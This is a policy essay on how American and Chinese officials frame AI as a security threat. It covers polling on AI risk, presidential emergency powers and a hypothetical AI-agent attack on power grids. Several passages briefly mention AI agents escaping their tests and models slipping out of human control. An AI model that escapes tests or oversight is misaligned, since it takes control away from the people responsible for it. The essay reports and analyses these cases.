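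The warning was also a change of tone. Earlier that autumn, the state newspaper Global Times had reported on the Anthropic researchers who feared human extinction (translated by Cowhig in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, 2026). Beijing dismissed some of these warnings as "fearmongering". Thorbecke (2026) wrote in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that the government saw calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. But Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of the same dangers, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

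### Party, nation or humanity?

The Chinese texts differ in what they present as being in danger.

| Text | What is in danger | From what | What the speaker wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI plan, 2017 | The nation's competitiveness and security | Falling behind other countries | Local governments to build AI industries |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | The fate of humanity; the sovereignty of each state | Misuse of AI, including foreign interference | Cooperation, and respect for each country's laws |
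| Planning agency, November 2026 | Workers, and the orderly growth of AI | Incidents, security flaws and job losses | A faster law; disclosure by companies |
| *Qiushi*, November 2026 | Human survival; a fair share for developing countries | Models that escape control; governments that treat too much as a security issue | Human control and gradual cooperation |

None of them names the party, but Chinese law builds the party's position into the idea of national security. The National Security Law of 2015 defines national security as the absence of danger to a list of things that starts with the political regime, ahead of sovereignty and the welfare of the people. A speaker who wants to protect the nation is therefore also protecting the party.

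Several foreign journalists think Chinese officials worry most about AI's threat to party rule and social order. Pejakovic (2026), in *Jetzt hat sogar China Angst vor KI*, contrasts American executives who warn of extinction with party officials who fear losing power. The Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) argues that Beijing's more immediate fear is people using AI to tear society apart. The long list of forbidden political content in the 2024 standard supports this view. But officials can fear both unrest and uncontrolled AI. Censors would also be unable to control a model that its developers could not control, so the party largely shares humanity's interest in preventing loss of control.

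Speaking for humanity and protecting regime security are less compatible on openness. If China warns about AI on behalf of all countries, it invites them to ask for inspections and test results, whereas regime security favours secrecy. *Qiushi* avoids the conflict by insisting that each state may choose its own way of regulating AI.

### How American and Chinese security language reinforce each other

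In April 2026, the China committee of the US House of Representatives published *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, a report on how China acquires advanced AI. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University, replied that month in the South China Morning Post with *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*. The centre later republished the article (Xiao, 2026).

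Xiao focused on distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on the answers of a larger one. American companies had accused Chinese ones of copying their models this way. Xiao described distillation as a common technique of uncertain legality that American companies had also used on each other. Xiao argued that the US government had turned an intellectual property dispute into a national security question, and had moved more generally from AI safety towards strategic competition. Xiao warned that "excessive securitisation" would split the world into technological blocs and leave developing countries with fewer choices.

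Xiao passed quickly over whether the committee was right, with the phrase "whether fully substantiated or not". Securitization theory also sets that question aside, but doing so is convenient for an accused country. If Chinese companies did copy American models on a large scale, the committee had a reasonable complaint, however it phrased it.

Zhou Li (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理*, cites the Pentagon's action against Anthropic and the reported use of AI against Iran as evidence that the US government treats AI as an instrument of national security. A July commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong Yan, 2026), presents the attack on Hugging Face as proof that the American approach pays too little attention to safety. The November essay accuses "individual countries", apparently meaning the United States, of over-securitizing AI, and also criticizes export controls. It makes this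 accusation a few paragraphs after warning about human survival. The two positions are consistent only if the essay objects specifically to *national* security claims, which is roughly what Qing Yuan argues.

Americans read Chinese texts the same way. Bartley recalls that Western analysts connected the 2017 plan with China's policy of joining civilian and military technology, and took it as a sign of military ambition. The American commission on AI then recommended "choke points" to slow Chinese progress. When Washington restricted exports, Chinese planners concluded that they needed tighter central control, which looks to Washington like further evidence of a state-directed campaign. Each government's response to the other's security language gives the other a reason to keep using it, much as Sears's theory predicts.

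Appeals to protect humanity from AI also draw suspicion. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, Xiao's research centre, argues that American talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" makes Silicon Valley's companies look like indispensable partners in controlling the danger. It presents China's description of AI safety as a "global public good" as the better one. *Beijing's Campaign to Define the AI Age*, published by the American security website HSToday, treats Xi's safety proposals as a campaign for influence. Both may be partly right, because a government can sincerely warn of a shared danger and also hope to write the rules.

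Language probably explains only part of the rivalry between China and the United States. Export controls limit Chinese companies' access to chips however officials describe the controls, and Chinese models would worry American officials even if Beijing published nothing. The effects of speeches and events are hard to separate because the two usually occur together.

China and the United States have also reached some agreement despite hostile language. On 20 November 2026, the day after he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's published record of the meeting is short and adds little, as jacquesthibs notes, so the public knows what Xi accepted mainly from American accounts.

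## What acceptance a crisis would need before the state took extraordinary measures

Chinese leaders need little formal consent for emergency measures over AI, but an American president would need agreement that the threat is real, that the proposed measure is the right response, and that the government has legal authority to take it. By late 2026 most Americans accepted that AI posed some kind of threat. They were much less willing to support drastic measures, but laws Congress passed decades ago would let a president take some of them anyway.

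### Accepting the danger without accepting the response

Wertman and Kaunert (2022) write in *The Audience in Securitization Theory* that the Copenhagen School considers an issue securitized when the audience both believes the claim of a threat and supports extraordinary measures against it. Audiences often do one without the other. Klüfers and Fischer point out in *Audience* that large majorities in Western countries accepted terrorism as an existential threat but still argued fiercely over how to fight it.

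Klüfers and Fischer therefore add a third kind of acceptance to Balzacq's moral and formal support. This is acceptance of the chosen measure, which people judge largely by its benefits and drawbacks. The three kinds also influence each other over time. For example, a legislative vote can reassure doubtful citizens, and a large protest can frighten legislators before they vote.

A measure can fail even when hardly anyone disputes the threat. In 2002 the Pentagon began developing Total Information Awareness, a surveillance programme that would have searched private and public records for signs of terrorism. Wertman and Kaunert retell Mark Salter's account, in which the secretary of defense, the Pentagon's research agency and a review committee all supported the programme. The Senate rejected it in 2003, less than two years after the attacks of September 2001.

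Wertman and Kaunert also argue that a leader has to persuade some audiences because the law gives them a say and others because he believes he cannot act without them. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, King Fahd of Saudi Arabia wanted American troops to protect his kingdom, but he first obtained a religious ruling from the country's clerics. An American president might need the staff of AI companies in a similar way. They have no legal say in an emergency, but the government would struggle to run frontier models without them.

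Rita Floyd argues that securitization does not need an audience. She thinks Wæver included one based on his beliefs about how politics should work rather than on observation of how it does. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic without majority support, which fits her view, but Congress had approved the power to do so in advance.

### Iraq, 2003: what the British public doubted

Roe (2008), in *Actor, audience(s) and emergency measures*, divides securitization into two stages. In the first, identification, the public can support a leader's claim that something is a security issue. In the second, mobilization, an official body decides whether to allow extraordinary measures. Roe considers the second stage more important, citing the British decision to join the invasion of Iraq. On 18 March 2003, the House of Commons voted for war by 412 to 149, a month after one of the largest protest marches in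 British history.

Hayes reports in *British political identity and Iraq* that polls before the invasion of Iraq consistently found that a majority thought the country threatened the United Kingdom. Most people, however, would support force only if the United Nations authorized it. In March 2002 Tony Blair had written to his chief of staff that the job of persuasion seemed "very tough" and that the government should talk more about the nature of Saddam Hussein's regime. That approach convinced most people of the threat. But Blair had also argued that an invasion would uphold the UN's credibility, so it hurt him badly when the Security Council did not authorize one.

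Hayes's evidence suggests that Blair mostly had the first kind of acceptance, lacked the second and won the third. Dividing support only into moral and formal hides this, because a public that believed in the threat can be mistaken for one that did not.

Two other facts complicate the case. British law did not require the vote, because ministers could exercise the Crown's power to go to war. Blair needed Parliament for political reasons, much as King Fahd needed the clerics. British opinion also moved in favour of the war for a time once the fighting began. A government that acts first may therefore win acceptance afterwards, at least while the measure seems to be working.

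### How worried are Americans?

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults published on 30 September, found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. The wording makes it easy to report concern, because someone who thinks extinction very unlikely could still be somewhat concerned that it "could potentially" happen. The poll also came out three weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, amid heavy coverage of AI agents that had escaped their tests.

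When the same poll asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 87% of Americans in a 2025 Gallup survey thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within two decades. Gallup conducted the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded to continue the work of the AI commission he had chaired. A president who blamed a foreign attacker would be making a claim that fit what most Americans already expected.

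People can worry without wanting to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, each person saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling, so a typical message came up about three times per person.

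Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also scored well. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall. Those about weapons of mass destruction scored in between and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Someone seeking Republican support for an emergency measure might therefore do better to talk about biological weapons than about extinction.

People had to choose between messages, so the results rank the messages but don't show how persuasive each one is. Someone could find the extinction warning convincing and still rank it below one about children. Trippenbach and colleagues also want to mobilize the public, and three messages are a small sample of what could be said about extinction. The test predates the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation, which may have made loss of control seem less abstract. The results are still a good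 reason not to read the 73% as support for emergency powers.

### The measures people support

Most Americans want AI regulated. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), a survey of 1,330 citizens in February and March, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed.

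Far fewer want to halt development. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of AI development, 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll published earlier that month, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

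These answers mostly call for measures that ordinary politics can provide. Congress could pass laws requiring safety standards or a slower pace, after hearings and subject to appeal. None of the questions asked whether the government should be allowed to seize a company or act in secret.

#### How the alternative changes the answer

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gives the best evidence on how question wording affects support for federal oversight of AI. The institute, which favours stronger rules for AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 10 and 11 June, with a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points. It asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%.

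| Question | Support for oversight | Opposition or other option |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 13% |
| Focus on safety review or on AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or a light touch | 68% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| A formal review process before release | 65% | 19% |
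| Standards led by government or by companies | 62% | 24% |
| Federal national-security testing | 59% | 23% |

National-security testing had the least support, which counts against the idea that the word "security" automatically wins consent. Its support was 12 points below that for mandatory safety testing, although both questions asked people to support or oppose a single proposal. More Republicans than Democrats supported national-security testing (65% to 56%). The questions also differed in other ways, so the gap may partly reflect distrust of the federal government. A fair test would use questions that differ only in whether they say "safety" or "national security".

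In the survey, support for drastic measures also depended heavily on the alternatives. When voters had to choose between no regulation and a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, they chose the ban by 63% to 17%. When mandatory standards were also an option, only 21% chose the ban. Support for banning local data centres likewise fell from 57% to 38%. In a crisis, a president could win majority support for emergency action by presenting it as the only alternative to doing nothing, but could lose that majority if an opponent proposed a credible milder measure.

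The most popular idea was a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, with 86% in favour. Of the results, this is the closest to public acceptance of an emergency power. But people tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements in surveys. The question also did not say who would control the switch, and voters who trust a safety agency with it may not trust a president.

#### If a rival goes first

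Foreign competition can change opinion. In Gallup's survey, 39% of respondents supported American development of autonomous weapons and 48% opposed it. When Gallup asked them to suppose that other countries had developed such weapons first, support rose to 53% and opposition fell to 32%. Sears described the same pattern among leaders.

Surveys give a less clear picture of how much Americans care about the race when they aren't asked to imagine losing it. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% rated American leadership in AI at 6 or more on a 0-to-10 scale. In the AP-NORC poll of October 2026, slightly fewer than half thought competing with China was extremely or very important. Much of the difference may come from the scales, since 6 out of 10 is just above the middle. The AP-NORC poll also listed other goals, and human control and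 protecting workers both ranked well above competition.

### Who should run the most powerful systems?

In March and April 2025, RAND also asked its sample of 2,000 adults whom they would trust most "to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that "none of the above" was the most common single answer. Among people who chose an arrangement, more than half picked either a partnership of several countries or one between government and business. Fewer chose the US government alone.

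Concern about Chinese leadership, by contrast, was associated with choosing the US government. Sargent and colleagues used a statistical model that compares each option with "none of the above" while holding age, income, sex and other attitudes constant. Each extra point of concern was associated with odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above" that were about 1.14 times as high (a coefficient of 0.135). The coefficient for multinational partnerships was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

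People who thought monitoring AI was important leaned instead toward a multinational partnership. Each additional point on the importance scale was associated with about 23% higher odds of choosing one, compared with about 12% for the US government. Fear of China may therefore help a president who wants national control, while fear of AI itself may help one who wants an international agreement. These are correlations, so a speech that raised either fear might not change which arrangement people prefer.

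No pollster appears to have asked Americans about a state project to build AGI, like the one Congress's commission on China recommended in 2024. The closest evidence is a Verasight survey of 1,690 adults, in which 69% supported forcing AI companies to transfer half their stock to a public wealth fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). Bernie Sanders had proposed such a fund in the Senate.

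The argument for that fund was economic. Technology companies accounted for nearly a third of American layoffs in the first half of 2026 while spending more on AI, and the fund would give the public a share of the gains. It would not put officials in charge of the laboratories or make research secret, so the 69% is weak evidence of support for a national AGI effort.

Other polls come somewhat closer, but their results conflict. People's Policy Project's *Popularist Public Ownership* (2026) found that many more Democratic voters supported public ownership *and operation* of AI than opposed it. The project campaigns for public ownership and polled only that party's voters. Blue Rose Research (2026) concluded that the public's mandate is "not for the government to run the industry" but for it to protect people and make the economy fairer. A survey reported by The Washington Times (2025) did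 mention national security, and 62% thought the government should have a stake in security-related firms that receive taxpayers' money. A 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel prompted that question, and holding such a stake is very different from running an AI laboratory.

### The powers a president already has

Legal authority may be the easiest kind of acceptance to obtain, because Congress has given much of it in advance. Floyd, in *Extraordinary or ordinary measures*, observes that few securitizations today involve a leader deciding alone that there is an emergency and what to do about it. A US president would normally look for a statute first. Three statutes are especially relevant to AI companies.

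| Law | What the president must do first | What it allows | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act (1950) | Find that an order is necessary or appropriate for national defence | Put government orders first; allocate materials, services and facilities; collect information from industry | Cannot compel people to work; contains no general power to take over a company; Congress must periodically renew most of it |
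| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | Declare an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes at least largely from abroad | Investigate, regulate or block transactions in which foreigners have an interest | Does not cover purely domestic dealings; exempts information and personal communications |
| National Emergencies Act (1976) | Declare an emergency and name the laws he intends to use | Makes available the emergency powers in more than a hundred other laws | Grants no powers itself; an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it |

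#### Directing companies under the Defense Production Act

A president can invoke the Defense Production Act without a declared emergency. In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties have turned a law for wartime mobilization into a general economic tool by stretching the meaning of national defence. In 2020 Trump used it to order General Motors to make ventilators. In 2023 Biden used its information-gathering power to require developers of the largest AI models to report their safety tests.

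In an AI emergency, US officials could use priority orders under the Defense Production Act to claim chips and computing time. The act also gives competing companies some protection from antitrust law when they cooperate under government supervision, which could help AI companies defend against an attack together. To control the distribution of something in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence. Officials could probably make that case for advanced chips.

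The act does not clearly let a president order a company to stop training a model, and a court might see diverting the company's chips as in effect a ban. It is also unclear whether the act can force a company to supply a product it has chosen not to make, such as a model without its usual safeguards. Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic in roughly this way in February 2026 but never did, so no court has ruled on it.

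#### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) works best against foreign threats, such as an attack from abroad. Presidents have used it to restrict American investment in Chinese AI and to call for rules requiring cloud companies to check the identity of foreign customers. IEEPA would fit poorly if an American company's model escaped from a test on American computers, because the threat would be domestic.

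IEEPA's exemption for information could matter too. In 2020 Trump tried to use IEEPA to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, and two federal judges blocked him partly because of that exemption. Congress then passed its own law against TikTok in 2024, which the Supreme Court upheld in January 2025. A chatbot's answers are also information, so its developer would probably claim the same exemption. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA does not let the president impose tariffs, which suggests the justices will not read every economic power into it.

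IEEPA allows the government to confiscate property during armed hostilities or after a foreign attack, but only the property of foreigners who took part or helped. It would not allow officials to take an American laboratory because foreigners had misused its model.

#### What would need Congress

Taking over AI companies, merging them into a state project, funding that project or requiring developers to obtain a licence would almost certainly need new legislation. Some older laws come close to allowing a seizure. One lets a president take over a plant that refuses an order for goods Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces. Another, from 1934, lets a president take control of wire communications during a war or the threat of one. Congress wrote these laws with factories and telephone networks in mind, and it is uncertain whether either covers an AI laboratory or a data centre.

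An emergency declaration can help a president get around Congress's control of money, within limits. After Congress refused to provide the full amount he wanted for a border wall, Trump declared an emergency at the Mexican border in 2019 and redirected $3.6 billion from military construction to the wall. Both chambers voted to end the emergency, but he vetoed their resolution. A president can therefore declare an emergency alone and keep Congress from ending it unless two-thirds of each chamber votes to override his veto.

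#### What courts could stop

The most important precedent is Harry Truman's seizure of most of the country's steel mills in April 1952, during the Korean War, to prevent a strike that he said would endanger the troops. He reported to Congress the next day, and Congress did nothing. In June the Supreme Court ruled against him because neither the Constitution nor any statute gave him the power. The Court did not have to dispute the army's need for steel, because even a real threat would not by itself have given him the authority.

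Truman's defeat in the steel seizure case would make it hard to defend seizing an AI company without a clear statute. Even with a statute, the Constitution would require the government to pay for what it took, which could mean hundreds of billions of dollars for the largest companies. The two rulings on the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic suggest that the choice of statute can decide a case.

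Courts may be too slow to prevent the first effects of emergency measures. Truman held the steel mills for almost eight weeks before the Supreme Court ruled against him. In Canada, Justin Trudeau used emergency powers in February 2022 against truckers protesting pandemic rules, and ended the emergency after nine days. A federal court ruled almost two years later that he had acted unreasonably. An AI model that officials had switched off could go back online after such a ruling, but the ruling might come too late to help the company if its customers had already left.

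### An imagined attack, from first statement to final measure

Suppose that one January, AI agents break into the control systems of electricity companies in four states. Hospitals switch to generators, and several patients die. The agents are still spreading. They run on an American company's model, but investigators do not know whether the attackers are using ordinary paid accounts or a stolen copy. Intelligence officials think the attackers are foreign.

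#### The first day: who did it?

The president says on television that the country is under attack and will do whatever is necessary. He needs the public to believe him, and it helps that the deaths are visible, that he has the authority of his office, and that most Americans already expected an attack of this kind. He has made a securitizing move, but he has not yet asked for anything specific.

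The claim could fail if the supposed foreign attack turns out to be an American company's test that got out of control. The evidence may also be classified, and people will remember the senator's exaggerated account of what Mythos did to government systems. Trump would have to explain why he had called fears of human extinction from AI a hoax. He would also have to explain why his vice president had praised working with AI companies over regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. This record may not hurt him much, since an attack on the power supply is a different threat from human extinction, and a reluctant speaker can be more convincing than one who has always predicted disaster.

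#### The second day: switching off the model

Officials ask the company to block the attackers' accounts or shut the model down. They need only the company's agreement, which it has strong reasons to give. If it refuses, the Commerce Department can in effect force the model offline with export controls, as it did in June 2026.

At this stage, an audience that accepts the threat would probably also accept closing the service, because that measure is easy to understand and reverse. But if the attackers have stolen a copy of the model, closing the service would not stop them, and it could leave defenders as short of American tools as Hugging Face was.

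#### The first two weeks: taking computing power

The power companies need help finding and repairing flaws in their software. The president invokes the Defense Production Act to put their orders for computing time ahead of other customers'. He can do this without a vote in Congress, but he needs engineers at the AI companies to cooperate, because the act cannot force them to work. They may insist on knowing that the government will use their models only for defence.

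This step is unusual, but it is not an extraordinary measure on a strict definition, because Congress authorized such orders in 1950. It would probably meet little public resistance unless it made ordinary services fail. A company could sue, arguing that the order is too large or has nothing to do with national defence, but few judges would want to block it during a blackout.

#### The following month: a halt to training

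By now the power is back. Some advisers want to stop every company from training more capable models until the government knows how to prevent another attack. This would be the first measure to override the companies' normal rights on a large scale, and it could gain some of the three kinds of acceptance but not others.

Most people would still believe in the threat. Support for a halt would probably rise above the 30% in the September 2026 poll. Evidence from other countries also suggests that people can stay hawkish even after good defences have limited the damage, as Singer (2024) found in *Public Opinion and National Security* among Israelis after the Iron Dome system had begun to intercept most of the rockets fired at them. But hawkish voters might want to punish the attacker and build stronger models rather than stop building them. Opponents of a halt would say that China would keep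 building models. They could also propose mandatory security standards, which the AI Policy Institute's survey suggests many supporters of a ban would prefer.

A president who ordered a halt without Congress would also have a weak legal case. IEEPA depends on a foreign threat and a foreign interest, so it is a poor basis for stopping an American company from training on its own computers. Companies could ask a judge to block the order within days. The president would have a much better case if Congress authorized the halt first.

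On 14 September 2001, three days after the attacks on New York and Washington, Congress authorized military force with only one member voting against. Presidents relied on that short text for operations in several countries over the next two decades. In an AI crisis, a frightened Congress might pass a similarly broad law before anyone had settled which measures would help, and the need for a vote would then be a weaker safeguard than it seems in calmer times.

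#### Months later: control of the laboratories

The last proposal is to bring the leading laboratories under government command, so that no private company controls systems this dangerous and the country can build better defences before its enemies do. If the president did this without a clear statute, it would plainly be an extraordinary measure, and Truman's case suggests the president would lose in court. Even with a statute, the president would need Congress to fund the project every year and researchers to stay.

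Public agreement would be hard to predict because nobody has measured it. People who worry most about China might accept government control, while those who worry most about AI might want other countries to share that control. Delay would also make government control harder to establish. Floods and cyberattacks usually leave the news long before a legislature finishes a complicated bill, and companies that welcomed help during the blackout would be ready to challenge the government in court within months.

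Smaller measures could last much longer. Once companies have built a channel for priority orders or secret briefings, officials have little reason to close it. The president can also renew a declared emergency each year without asking anyone to agree again. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, ten days after students took American diplomats hostage. The hostages came home in January 1981, but later presidents renewed the emergency for more than four decades.
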